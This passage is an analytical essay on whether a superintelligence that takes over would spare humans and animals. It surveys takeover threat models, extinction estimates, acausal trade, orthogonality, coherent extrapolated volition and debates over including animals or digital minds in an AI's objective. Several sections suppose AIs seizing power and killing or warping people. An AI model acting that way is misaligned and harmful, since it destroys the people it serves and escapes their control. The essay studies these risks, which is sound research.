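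Some life would take fewer resources to keep than other life, which gives an AI more reason to spare it. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would power everybody alive. Earth receives about 200,000 times as much sunlight. Growing food wastes a lot of energy, but an AI that wanted only to keep people alive could still save most of the sunlight by giving up wetlands. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth's environment would take more resources than keeping people physically alive, which would take more than keeping them as uploads, or digital copies of their brains. He thought uploads would take perhaps a trillionth of the AI's resources, and that even preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth.

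### Reasons that need no kindness

An indifferent optimiser would keep the living things that were useful to it. The usual hope for people is that it would trade with them. Under comparative advantage, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania. Working alone, Freedonia needs 26 hours of labour to make 30 of each, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia needs only 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

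The example assumes that Sylvania continues to exist whatever happens. If Freedonia could put Sylvania's land to better use than the Sylvanians do, it might gain more from conquest than from trade. Benson-Tilsen and Soares found the same in their model, where the agent trades only as long as it gains more by trading than by taking. Soares mentions horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. A superintelligence could presumably rearrange almost any animal, including people, into something that served it better. Frogs have nothing to trade, and a machine could do whatever they do for a paperclip factory.

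The wetland has a better claim as a source of information. An unstudied species may carry information that exists nowhere else, whereas people have already written down a great deal about themselves. *Epistle to the successor*, a plea to a future superintelligence, asks it to spare the whole biosphere for reasons like this. A system that expects to learn much more should avoid choices it can't easily reverse, and restoring an ecosystem may take more resources than leaving it alone.

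Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that curiosity would lead an AI to preserve life. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* they argue that an AI that valued interesting things could almost certainly make more interesting ones out of the same matter, and that an AI that valued its history could keep a record of it without keeping anybody alive. A complete scan of a wetland's frogs would probably serve these purposes as well as the frogs themselves, in which case curiosity would protect the wetland only until the scan was finished.

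It might also keep living things because of what other powerful agents would do. For Greenblatt, these include aliens it might one day meet and trade with, and agents it will never meet. Some theorists think two agents that never meet could still make a deal, known as acausal trade, if each could predict what the other would do. The AI might also suspect that it is in a simulation whose makers will reward it for sparing people. Only a few of these agents would have to care, and sparing life would take few of the AI's resources. Yudkowsky and Soares think the most likely version of this is an AI that stores records of humans and sells copies to aliens, which they don't regard as survival.

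Whether this would help animals depends on what the other agents care about. Drescher suggests that an aversion to suffering is among the values they would be most likely to share, and that they might agree on a rule against creating more suffering. But an AI could obey such a rule and still take over every solar system it could reach, partly to prevent life from evolving there, so the rule might not protect the wetland.

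### A trace of kindness

Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that everybody would die if AIs had all the power and neither a motive of their own nor an outside incentive to keep people alive. They disagree about whether a real AI would be that indifferent.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a superintelligence might well not be indifferent, because it could have some kindness, by which he means caring a little about whether existing weak creatures get what they want. He thinks people collectively would spend well over a millionth of their resources on this, with a small part going to cows, even though evolution did not select for kindness to cows. He argues that AI systems have at least a comparable chance of acquiring some kindness, because developers train them to imitate people and to appear kind. He thinks a billionth of an AI's resources would be enough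 to spare people's lives.

According to Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that human kindness came from a long list of accidents, such as our ancestors' need to trade favours and their use of empathy to predict one another. On this view, a machine without that history would have almost no chance of becoming kind. Christiano argues instead that if ten separate causes each add some kindness, kindness probably arises easily.

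Soares questioned whether people are kind in Christiano's sense at all. He wrote that he might pay $5 to give all fish what they want, but not if the same $5 could turn them into creatures that understood friendship. He and Yudkowsky develop the worry in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, where they argue that most of the many ways to care slightly about humans turn out badly. An AI might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of the world, or it might edit people until it liked them better. It might also decide that all life forms count nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They present the last outcome as a failure, which it would be for humans but not for nematodes.

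Soares said the exchange made him think it slightly more likely that an AI would keep people around and warp them instead of killing them.

Estimates differ widely, and all are guesses. Christiano thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. In 2025 notes that he called low-effort, Greenblatt gave about an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that this motive would fail to save them. After adjusting for stronger motives and for AIs that don't want to expand quickly, he estimated a 15% chance of extinction through industrial growth. Adding 4% for AIs that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover itself brings the total to roughly 25%. He expected about half of all people to die. A reader who replied to him shared many of his intuitions but gave no more than a 10–15%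 chance that the AI would care even a little.

In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin replied in 2026 that either almost everyone or almost no one would probably die. He argued that people would fight back if the oceans began to boil, and the AI would then either lose or kill them all. He noted that about half of fatal air crashes kill everyone on board and few kill a middling share. He expected about 89% of people to die if AI took over.

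These figures don't cover frogs and can't be carried over to them. A virus designed to kill people might leave the wetland untouched, so in the early stages frogs could well be safer than we are. Once industry expands, they are in much more danger. As Greenblatt notes, an AI with a very small motive to keep humans alive might boil the oceans and put the humans in a shelter. Frogs would then survive only if the AI's kindness extended to animals, or if the surviving people had enough resources and interest to keep some frogs with them.

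### How people have treated other species

Both sides appeal to how humans treat other species, the closest precedent we have. Much of the harm we do is accidental. In *Won’t AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares mention the gastric-brooding frog, which died out with little public attention while people campaigned for pandas. Nobody seems to have wished the frog any harm. Extinctions like this support the argument that an indifferent superintelligence would destroy life, because they show that wiping out a species takes little malice.

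Farmed cows give little reason to think that a species would survive and live well by being useful to a superintelligence. Cows are numerous because we eat them and drink their milk, but their usefulness does little to make their lives long or pleasant. Soares suspects that the cow population might collapse if people learned to grow meat in laboratories. An AI with no use for animals would at least have no reason to farm them.

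Human conservation is the best evidence that a superintelligence might spare other life. People keep horses they no longer need for work because they like them, and they protect some animals at real expense. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this concern is patchy. We would eliminate the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and with better technology we might redesign the wasps and flies whose larvae eat their hosts alive. But some of the patchiness may arise because people fail to act on concerns they do have. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations almost never act on very small priorities that need few resources and are unrelated to their other work. An AI running an enormous industrial expansion might be better at acting on them.

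The comparison with how people treat other species is imperfect in both directions. People depend on other species for food and cannot yet replace them, which gives us a reason for restraint that a superintelligence would lack. But we have done much of our damage because avoiding it was expensive, whereas an AI with the energy of a star could avoid it using a small fraction of its resources. The most important difference is that people care about animals to some degree. Conservation is therefore evidence that slight concern can save some species, not that life would be safe with an optimiser that had no concern for it.

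### Whether intelligence brings moral insight

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It is the usual reply to the suggestion that a mind clever enough to dismantle the Sun would also see that it shouldn't. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* explains that the thesis claims only that AIs that make paperclips are among the possible designs, and that nice ones are too. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises some advocates for moving from the claim that an unfriendly AI is possible to the claim that it is likely.

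Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argued in 2021 that the argument for expecting catastrophe from superintelligence uses "intelligence" in two senses. The thesis that any intelligence can go with any goal, they say, is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goals one has. The claim that superintelligence would escape our control is about general intelligence, which covers everything humans can think about, including ethics. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. They ask why, if it can work out that killing all humans would improve its chances, it can't also work out that killing all humans is bad. Häggström (2021) sets out their argument and replies to it in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

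Häggström argues that a superintelligence certainly could consider whether another goal would be better than its own, but it would judge the alternatives by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximiser considering whether to switch to preserving ecosystems would compare how many paperclips each choice leads to, so it would nearly always keep its goal. He describes an exception in which a stronger AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offers 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. The maximiser agrees because switching leads to more paperclips.

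An indifferent superintelligence might fully understand that draining a wetland reduces the pleasure in the world, and not care. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this in *Orthogonality* with birds that find it self-evident that a nest should hold a prime number of stones. An alien could build its nests differently without being mistaken about which numbers are prime.

Häggström argues that moral insight could save anybody only if three disputed doctrines are all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels it to act on them. He calls this the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it but doesn't rule it out, and he admits that his reply is slightly circular because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal, such as making paperclips. Even if the Tall Order holds, an AI that acted morally might not spare the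 beings that now exist. If only pleasure had value, for example, replacing them all could be the right thing to do.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) tries to derive ethics without assuming moral truths. Even "maximise paperclips" is too vague to program, because it doesn't settle whether to count staples, paperclips 20 nanometres long, or paperclips in a universe with no paper left to clip. An AI would have to work out the details of its goal, and Petersen thinks it could do so only by looking for the most coherent fit among its beliefs and aims, including the aims of its future selves. Because software can copy itself, there would be no sharp line between a future self and a descendant that carries on the same project. The project also began with the AI's human designers, whose aims are bound up with other people's. An AI that sought coherence among all these aims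 would be doing something very close to ethics.

Petersen gave this about a 30% chance of being right. He conceded that an AI might not have to work out its goal if somebody could specify a paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the size. He also raised an objection from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, that a perfectly coherent Caligula might aim to maximise suffering.

The argument is weaker still for animals. It uses shared projects to link the machine to its designers, and the designers to the rest of humanity. Petersen then extends it to "all creatures' goals" without explaining how this includes frogs, which took no part in the project. Even this extension leaves out the reeds, because they have no goals.

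## Whose interests enter the objective: humans only or all sentient beings

If being intelligent doesn't make a superintelligence care about frogs, its designers have to decide whether its objective includes frogs' interests. To avoid taking sides, they could ask the system to work out what people would want on reflection, but they would still have to choose whose wishes it starts from.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

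In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) introduces his proposal (CEV) with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, because Fred would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

CEV does the same for all of humanity, on much harder questions. The system builds a model of each person's mind and changes it in four ways:

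1. It adds knowledge, as with Fred and the diamond.
2. It adds time and ability to think. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week.
3. It moves the model towards the kind of person its original wishes to be. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. If Fred's real motive is hatred, and he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it, the system leaves the killing out of his volition.
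4. It lets the models influence one another, because people don't form their values alone in a padded cell.

The system then looks for wishes that the models share, allowing for how strong those wishes are in each model. Where humanity's course depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the system keeps their options open. People's extrapolated wishes also determine which of their desires should count, and whether to replace the whole procedure.

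Yudkowsky wanted the system to be more cautious about wishes that are less predictable, less consistent or harder to explain to the person as they are now. He also thought it should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. The second rule would help protect a wetland, because people's extrapolated wishes could stop somebody draining it more easily than they could have a new one created. But he came to doubt whether these rules belonged in the initial design.

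He meant CEV only as a starting point. The system would begin with the billions of humans now alive, and their extrapolated majority could decide in the next round whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees. He listed caging chimpanzees among the common practices that people might one day see as crimes.

Yudkowsky's later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the restriction to "currently existing humans". The superintelligence does what they would want if they knew everything it knows, could consider all the arguments, knew themselves perfectly and had better self-control. It acts only where most of them would want the same thing. Nearly everybody would presumably want not to be turned into paperclips, so it prevents that, but it lets people choose their own pizza toppings. Yudkowsky now considers CEV far too difficult for a first superintelligence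 and suggests it for a second one, after a more limited system has removed the immediate danger.

### Choices the system cannot make for its designers

Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that CEV is a form of social choice, a procedure for turning many individuals' views into one decision. Anyone who designs such a procedure must decide whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

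Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because it needs some answer to each before it can work anything out. Baum compares this to voting on who gets to vote. Women in the United States first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. A system could likewise ask its extrapolation base, the beings whose wishes it combines, whether to admit frogs, but somebody must already have chosen that base.

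Values are hard to measure even in people. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses compared with present ones. The rates ran from −6%, which makes the future more important than the present, to infinity, which makes it worthless. Part of the variation came from differences in how the studies measured the rates. Cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires. An AI could watch their behaviour or scan their brains, but its designers would have to make sweeping assumptions about what the results meant.

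Combining people's views can fail even when each person's view is clear. Suppose three people are deciding what to do with a piece of land. From best to worst, one ranks the options farm, forest, wetland; another ranks them forest, wetland, farm; and the third ranks them wetland, farm, forest. Two of the three prefer farm to forest, two prefer forest to wetland, and two prefer wetland to farm. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so somebody has to choose a further rule to reach a decision. Such choices also arise outside CEV. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik observe in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that work on value alignment in general tends to combine views across society, often implicitly.

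Counting "everybody" also leaves the question of standing open. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether it includes embryos, foetuses, brain-dead people, and patients with severe dementia or in a permanent vegetative state. He also asks whether the two surgically separated halves of a split-brain patient's brain should each get their own weight. He then asks about the dead, people not yet born, higher animals and other sentient creatures, digital minds, and extraterrestrials. He mentions the option of starting with the adults alive when the AI is created and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whether to expand the base. That would leave out children, and Baum notes that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15.

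### The case for counting only humans

Arbital gives several reasons for leaving other mammals out of the base. One is that we could be wrong about how much they matter. If people would decide on reflection that animals deserve protection, or even a share in the decision, their extrapolated wishes will provide it. If people would decide otherwise, including animals from the start would build a mistake into the system.

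Animals' extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. Nobody knows what a wasp would want if it knew everything. Arbital describes a scenario in which animals outvote humans and choose a world where they become god-emperors who rule over other, suffering animals.

Another reason is fairness between people. The ecologist who loves the wetland and a neighbour who doesn't care about it each have one share of influence over the future, and the ecologist can use some of hers to protect frogs. If the designers put the frogs in the base, her side gets its way without using any of her share, and the neighbour may reasonably ask why the designers listened to her rather than to him. On this view, animals don't need shares of their own, because they will receive as much protection as the people who care about them are willing to provide from their own shares.

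Another argument for including only humans is based on power. People can fund an AI project, join it, obstruct it or race to build a rival. Animals can do none of this, so nobody needs their agreement. Yudkowsky wanted a starting point that would give nobody a motive to fight over the design, and "everyone now alive" is simple enough for strangers to agree on without long negotiations. If one group insists on including animals, another may insist on including everyone who has ever lived, and agreement becomes less likely. Someone who cares deeply about animals could accept this argument if a fight over whom to include would probably lead to an AI that is worse for animals too.

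Arbital concedes that the worries about error and strange wishes would also justify extrapolating only the builders' own wishes, because the builders might be wrong to include the rest of humanity, and other people's extrapolated wishes might contain horrors too. The case for drawing the line around humanity therefore has to depend on fairness and the need for agreement.

A reader commenting on the Arbital page points out that if an agreement is meant to avoid conflict, it would naturally give each party enough influence to have no reason to break away. Equal shares would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator involved, so an agreement that reflected power alone would give the rich and well placed more than an equal share. Equality among humans therefore needs some moral justification, and it is then fair to ask why that justification should cover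 only humans.

Yudkowsky admitted in 2004 that beings outside the base could suffer badly. If only 20% of people turned out to care about being nice, the rest might vote to let anyone with computing power do whatever they like with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule would harm none of the voters. He called this a real possibility but refused to block it in advance, because programmers who adjusted the outcome to suit themselves would be taking over the world.

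Arbital proposes checking the result against the extrapolated wishes of the people who contributed to the project. If they would reject it, the system would try again without the parts of humanity that would disregard everyone else if they had unchecked power. If they would reject the second result too, the system would shut down. This check could save the tortured minds, but only if the contributors cared about them.

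### The case for including every sentient being

The philosopher Adrià Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes sentientist coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would fulfil what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they had much longer to think in better conditions. For a squirrel, as for a person, the system would build a model of its mind and improve that model rather than the squirrel itself. Moret thinks any sentient being at least wants good experiences and wants to avoid bad ones, which gives the system a starting point.

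Moret would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, so he treats the possibility that animals matter as a reason to put them in the base. This reverses Arbital's argument from error, which favours leaving them out because they might not matter.

His main argument compares a CEV of humans to one that extrapolates only men, or only the chief executive of the laboratory that builds the AI. The men might decide on reflection to count women's interests equally, and the chief executive might turn out to care about everyone. Most of us would still reject both plans if we could include all of humanity, because the excluded people would matter only as far as those included cared about them. Animals are in the same position in a CEV of humans.

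Moret thinks animals would be in more danger than the excluded humans. People tend to care more about those who are close and similar to them, and animals and digital minds are more distant than any human. He also points to the historical record, asking us to imagine a world where men had treated women as people now treat animals in factory farms, keeping them in unbearable conditions and killing almost all of them before adulthood. We would trust a men-only CEV even less in that world, and we are in a similar position when deciding whether to trust a humans-only CEV with animals. However, extrapolation is meant to remove habits that people would regret.

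The outcome he fears most is astronomical suffering, suffering on a cosmic scale that far exceeds all the suffering on Earth so far. A human civilisation with a superintelligence might spread wildlife to other planets because it finds nature beautiful, or by accident through contaminated spacecraft. The civilisation might also run detailed simulations of evolution or human history containing minds that can suffer. The AI might create programs inside itself that feel pain, if pain turned out to be useful for controlling them, as it was in evolution.

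Biological humans would be harder to harm on this scale. Digital minds are easy to copy, and wild animals breed without supervision, whereas people in misery would resist, try to improve their lives or stop having children. People can also tell others that they are suffering.

Moret gives no probability for any of this beyond saying that it isn't negligible, and relies instead on the size of the harm. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a trillion suffering minds, for instance, has the same expected number of victims as the certainty of a billion. But this reasoning gives weight to any small chance of an enormous harm, including harms that sentientist CEV might cause, so it can't support his proposal until someone compares those harms with the ones he wants to prevent. The argument also depends on the premise that animal suffering matters, so anyone who denies that has no reason to accept it.

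### Admitting beings who do not exist yet

Most of the beings a superintelligence affects may not exist when it starts. The simplest way to include them would be to have it choose the action that best fulfils the extrapolated wishes of everyone who would exist afterwards. Moret explains why this would be disastrous.

Suppose 1,000 beings exist, and the system measures success by adding up how far it fulfils each one's wishes, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it uses all its energy on them, it can give each of them 0.8, for a total of 800. If it instead uses half the energy to create and satisfy a million digital minds that want only for a certain light to stay on, the existing beings get 0.5 each and the new minds get 1 each, for a total of 1,000,500. The system therefore creates the million minds, even if nobody thinks a light staying on has any value, and from then on their wishes far outweigh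 everyone else's in the total.

The system can change whose wishes it follows by creating new minds. Moret therefore has it act, at each moment, on the extrapolated wishes of the beings that exist then. In the example, it compares 800 with 500 and doesn't create the minds unless the existing beings want them. Any new being's wishes count as soon as it exists. The existing beings can foresee that creating a billion minds means sharing power with them, and can take that into account when they choose.

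This rule is also meant to stop astronomical suffering. If humans wanted to run a simulation full of miserable creatures, the system might start it. The creatures would then enter the base and would want the suffering to end more strongly than most beings want anything, so Moret concludes that the system would almost certainly stop the simulation. His rule still permits some suffering before then, and a simulation could begin and end before the system next consults its base.

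A larger gap in the rule is that future beings have no say in what happens before they exist. If today's beings want to burn a fuel supply that can't be replaced, those who come later join the base after the fuel has gone. Baum warns of this problem when an AI gives standing only to the present generation. He considers posthumans, people whom technology has changed beyond the ordinary human range, a still harder case. If humanity prefers to stay as it is, whether posthumans ever exist could depend on whether they have standing before they exist. Moret's rule must deny them that standing, because granting it would also admit the minds that want only a light to stay on.

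### Predators, democracy and identity

Moret answers the worry about strange animal wishes by arguing that if extrapolated predators wanted a violent world, the wishes of their prey would be included too. The desire to escape unbearable suffering is probably the strongest that any sentient being can have, and astronomical suffering would involve an astronomical number of victims. This is a good reply if the system weighs wishes by strength and number, although it doesn't settle how to weigh an insect against a person. If the system acts only where wishes agree, the wishes of predators and prey might cancel out, leaving things as they are.

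Most people would probably vote against giving animals equal consideration, so imposing it may seem undemocratic. Moret replies that this objection assumes only humans have a claim to representation. According to one principle in democratic theory, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it, and a superintelligence would affect every sentient being. He adds that if powerful people had decided centuries ago whose interests count according to what seemed natural to them, they would have left out many humans, and we would now wish they had considered the moral reasons instead.

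He also finds a tension in the case for including only humans. Its defenders say that human concern will protect animals anyway, and that including animals would be unfair to people who don't want them included. But inclusion can be unfair to those people only if it changes the outcome. The two claims are consistent if the first means only that animals will be protected if enough people would care about them on reflection. This weaker claim gives little reassurance to someone who is mainly worried about the animals.

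The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has objected that CEV would end humanity as we know it. He argues that a system that adopts the values of a vastly improved version of us has to replace or rewire us to match. Moret answers that the system changes only its models of people and animals, and that the real ones stay as they are unless the modelled values favour changing them. If the system did enhance them, it could do so gradually, preserving their memories, relationships and many of their basic desires, so that each individual survived the change.

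He dismisses the possibility that the models would prefer to kill every sentient being and create new ones as highly implausible, and says nobody seriously defends that view. This seems too quick, because some versions of utilitarianism appear to imply it. Baum also doubts that idealised values are always better. His example is the philosopher David Benatar, who concluded after careful reasoning that it is wrong to have children and that humanity should therefore die out. Baum suspects that Benatar didn't want this before he began thinking about it. A mind that follows arguments much further than Benatar did could reach even less welcome conclusions.

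### Moret's own doubts

Moret claims only that there are strong reasons for sentientist CEV, and he allows that other reasons may outweigh them. One such reason is the danger of a near miss, in which a system learns almost the right values. It might correctly learn to value digital minds and create vast numbers of them, but fail to recognise when an unfamiliar kind of mind is in pain. A system that had never valued digital minds would be less likely to create so many.

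A worse accident would be a sign error that made the system maximise the opposite of its intended goal. If that goal captured what every sentient being wants, the system would pursue exactly what they all most want to avoid. A humans-only CEV with its sign reversed would also be horrifying, but it might have fewer victims.

These doubts are hard to reconcile with his main argument. He fears that a humans-only CEV would fill the universe with suffering minds because it gave their interests no weight, and that a faulty sentientist CEV would do so by mistake, despite giving their interests weight. Which danger is greater depends on how reliably a superintelligence could detect suffering and how many minds it would create under each goal, and nobody has good estimates of either.

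Moret's remaining worry is that the people who control the AI may strongly prefer a humans-only CEV, and that campaigning for the wider version could provoke a political backlash that leaves animals worse off than if nobody had tried. This is close to Arbital's argument from agreement, so Moret and Yudkowsky could support the same design while disagreeing about whether it is fair to animals.

### How far the comparison with excluded humans goes

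Moret's comparison works well against the argument from power. Arbital includes very young children and uncontacted tribes, who can't help or obstruct an AI project any more than frogs can. It leaves out the dead. Arbital's reasons for the difference are that ignoring powerless living people would be more obviously unkind, that these people will be present in the future, and that their relatives might take offence. But frogs will also be present in the future if the AI lets them live, and the ecologist might take offence on their behalf. The only reason Arbital gives that clearly excludes frogs is the simplicity of a line around living humans, and Moret answers that extrapolating a single person would be simpler still.

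The comparison is weaker when we consider how extrapolation would change an animal. A woman excluded from a men-only CEV already has views about justice and the kind of person she wants to be, which the procedure could extend, while a frog presumably has no wish to improve itself. If the system modelled a frog that understood philosophy, most of that frog's opinions might come from how the system added the understanding. Yudkowsky saw this problem even with babies. Extrapolating a six-month-old's wishes on their own might produce a "super-infant" instead of an adult, because nothing in a baby's mind aims at growing up.

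The comparison also depends on why a men-only CEV would be wrong. If it is wrong because women might be harmed, the same reason applies to frogs. But many people would object even if the men were certain to treat women well, because women are entitled to govern themselves alongside men. That objection is harder to apply to frogs. Democracies deny young children the vote without treating their pain as less important.

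So the comparison gives a stronger reason to count animals' interests than to give animals a vote. Designers could count those interests by adding an animal welfare term to the objective, like the frog term in the wetland case, and extrapolating only human volition for everything else. But they would then have to choose the term's weight themselves, which is the kind of decision CEV's supporters wanted to avoid.

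### Whether AI systems belong in the base

Digital minds are a harder case than animals, which at least have bodies and histories that resemble ours. Carl Shulman and Bostrom assumed in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that an AI with the right design could be conscious, and they noted that on some accounts a being can have moral status without consciousness. According to Baum, Yampolskiy argued that people should never build machines that would deserve standing, and should keep machines inferior and expendable.

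In 2026 AI companies disagreed publicly about whether to protect the welfare of AI models. Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, though it remained highly uncertain whether they have moral status, according to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (October 2026). Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, holds that AIs are not conscious and don't suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he had also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", arguing that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control.

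Suleyman could be right about control even if he is wrong about consciousness, because his point about control concerns what is safe to teach a model, and a being can matter even when it is dangerous to tell it so. On Moret's threshold, serious uncertainty about whether a model can feel would be enough to include it. The argument from power has the rather different and odd result that an AI strong enough to obstruct the project would have to be part of the agreement whether or not it could feel anything, while a frog that certainly could feel would be left out.

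Including AIs is risky because they can be copied. If each individual has one vote, a company that runs ten billion copies of a model can outvote humanity. Baum sees no comfortable solution. He compares taking the vote away from AIs because they are numerous to apartheid, under which South Africa's white minority disenfranchised the black majority. But counting every copy could give AIs control of the whole procedure.

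In a later paper, *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum warns that people could bias an AI's values by changing who makes up society, for instance through fertility policy or genocide. Digital minds would make this much easier, because a developer can shape what they want and how many copies exist. Moret's rule stops the superintelligence from choosing whose values count once it is running, but it doesn't stop a company from creating many digital minds that share the company's preferences shortly before launch.

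## Whether human concern for animals would protect them

A goal that counts only people can still protect animals if people care about them and the system gives that care enough weight. Supporters of a humans-only CEV rely on this. But an ecologist who loves a wetland is one person among billions, so the survival of its frogs depends on how the system resolves conflicts between her wishes and other people's.

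### Strong wishes and weak wishes

Most people who buy chicken want a cheap dinner and don't want chickens to suffer. Many would be almost as happy with something else. A campaigner against factory farms may care more about closing them than about nearly anything else. But chicken buyers far outnumber campaigners, so the campaigners would lose a vote on closing the farms.

Yudkowsky wanted CEV to consider how strong and how clear each wish is, not only how many people share it. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 have a preference of strength 1 for keeping factory farms, 10 have a preference of strength 9 for closing them, and 30 have no preference. A vote would keep the farms by 60 to 10, but a system that added up strengths would close them by 90 to 60.

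Reflection might help the opponents further. Someone who wants cheap chicken but dislikes cruelty has conflicting wishes, and might want cheap chicken less after learning how the chickens live.

The argument depends on a common scale for the strength of different people's wishes, and there is no generally accepted one. If the ten opponents had a strength of 5 on that scale instead of 9, they would lose 50 to 60. The argument also depends on the strongest wishes favouring the animals, but some farmers and hunters care deeply about their way of life. People who love wild places often want them left alone, including the herons that eat the frogs, so strong concern for nature doesn't always mean concern for each animal in it.

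### What a cruel minority could demand

Rules that give a small group disproportionate power can also help people who want to do harm. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) describes how this could happen in a version of CEV that settles disagreements through an imaginary parliament. Each person has a delegate who perfectly represents their extrapolated wishes, and the delegates bargain and then vote on which AI to build.

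They have to act as if a lottery will settle the vote, so that a proposal with 1% of the votes has a 1% chance of winning. No lottery takes place, but this rule gives small groups bargaining power. Without it, Cederborg notes, any solid majority could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

He imagines a few fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics and want them to suffer as much as possible. They would want this even if nobody were bargaining, so they aren't bluffing. But they would trade a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

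Suppose the fanatics are 1% of the population. Everyone else values a good future at +1 and the maximum punishment at −100. If the two sides make no deal, each of the others expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

so they would rather accept a future that is worth nothing to them than leave the matter to the lottery. If the maximum punishment is worth −1,000, they expect about −9, and the fanatics can demand a future nine times as bad as a good one is good. Cederborg's point is that a superintelligence can probably always think of something worse, so there is hardly any limit to what the fanatics could extract. Arbital's page on CEV now carries a note about his objection.

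In a bargain like this, an opponent could exploit people's concern for animals. In Cederborg's illustration, the lesser punishment is to create 10¹⁵ minds for each heretic, designed to make that heretic care about them as much as possible, and then to torture them. Somebody who hated animal lovers could demand the same treatment for animals. The more the animal lovers cared, the more they would concede to prevent something worse.

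The danger comes more from the lottery than from counting the strength of people's wishes. If the system simply added up wishes, one fanatic opposed by 99 people, each with a wish of strength 1, would need a wish stronger than 99 to prevail, and designers could cap the strength of any one person's wish. In the lottery, the fanatics' leverage depends on how much the others fear them, which is harder to cap.

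Cederborg proposes that the AI ignore any wish about a person unless the wish expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person approves of the AI taking it into account. The fanatics could then no longer threaten anyone. But the rule protects only the individuals whose wishes the AI combines, so if they are all human, it does nothing for frogs and pigs. If designers extended it to pigs, the AI would have to ignore every wish to eat one, because such a wish doesn't express concern for the pig and a pig can't approve of the AI considering it. The extended rule would protect pigs far better than human concern does, but most people today would presumably reject it.

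### What people say and what they buy

These arguments are about what people would want on reflection. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, Dickens (2026) recalls that ten years ago he expected developers to build something like CEV, and was fairly confident that it would recognise factory farming as wrong. He no longer expects them to build it, because they now train models on human ratings and written lists of values. Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, thinks that if AI goes well for people, it will most likely have values close to those of an average person today.

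The evidence about those values is mixed. Eckerström Liedholm cites surveys in which people express some moral concern for farmed and wild animals, though less for pests such as rats and for animals that are hard to relate to, such as flies. Some people also support helping wild animals in certain narrow ways. But people slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for food, most of them chickens, and the number is still growing. Eckerström Liedholm concludes from what people buy that many barely care about the suffering of factory-farmed animals.

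What people say about their diets is a poor guide to what they eat. *AI and Cultivated Meat* (2026), from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, cites a study in which 59% of the meals people chose in a hypothetical exercise were meat-free, compared with 36% in actual sales.

An AI that learned from what people say would therefore give more weight to animals than one that learned from what they buy. It isn't obvious which would be closer to what people would want on reflection. Some people may buy factory-farmed chicken out of habit, because it is cheap, or because they have never considered where it comes from, and they could change their minds if they thought about it. Others may have already thought about it and decided that they don't mind.

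The historical record also supports both sides. In the discussion alongside an online debate on the subject, *AGI & Animals* (Tremlett, 2026) collected many comments arguing that technology has so far been good for people and terrible for animals, with factory farming as the main example. Erich Grunewald replied in that discussion that people's values have improved over the same period. He thinks technology made animal products so much cheaper to produce that the lower cost outweighed the improvement in values. He expects the effect on animals to reverse eventually, because animal meat has little room left to become cheaper or tastier, while the alternatives have a lot.

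### Whether cheap alternatives would end farming

Cultivated meat is the alternative to farmed meat that people most often expect AI to perfect. Producers grow it from animal cells in steel tanks, so nobody has to raise or slaughter an animal for each meal. If AI made cultivated meat cheap and delicious, people might abandon factory farms even if they cared little about animals.

Hannah McKay of Rethink Priorities questioned this in a post that *Best of: AGI & Animals Debate Week* named one of the five best in the debate. She argued that several things have to happen, and that better science achieves only some of them. She gave five steps example probabilities, which are not her forecasts, to show how quickly the odds fall.

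| Step | Example probability | Chance of getting this far |
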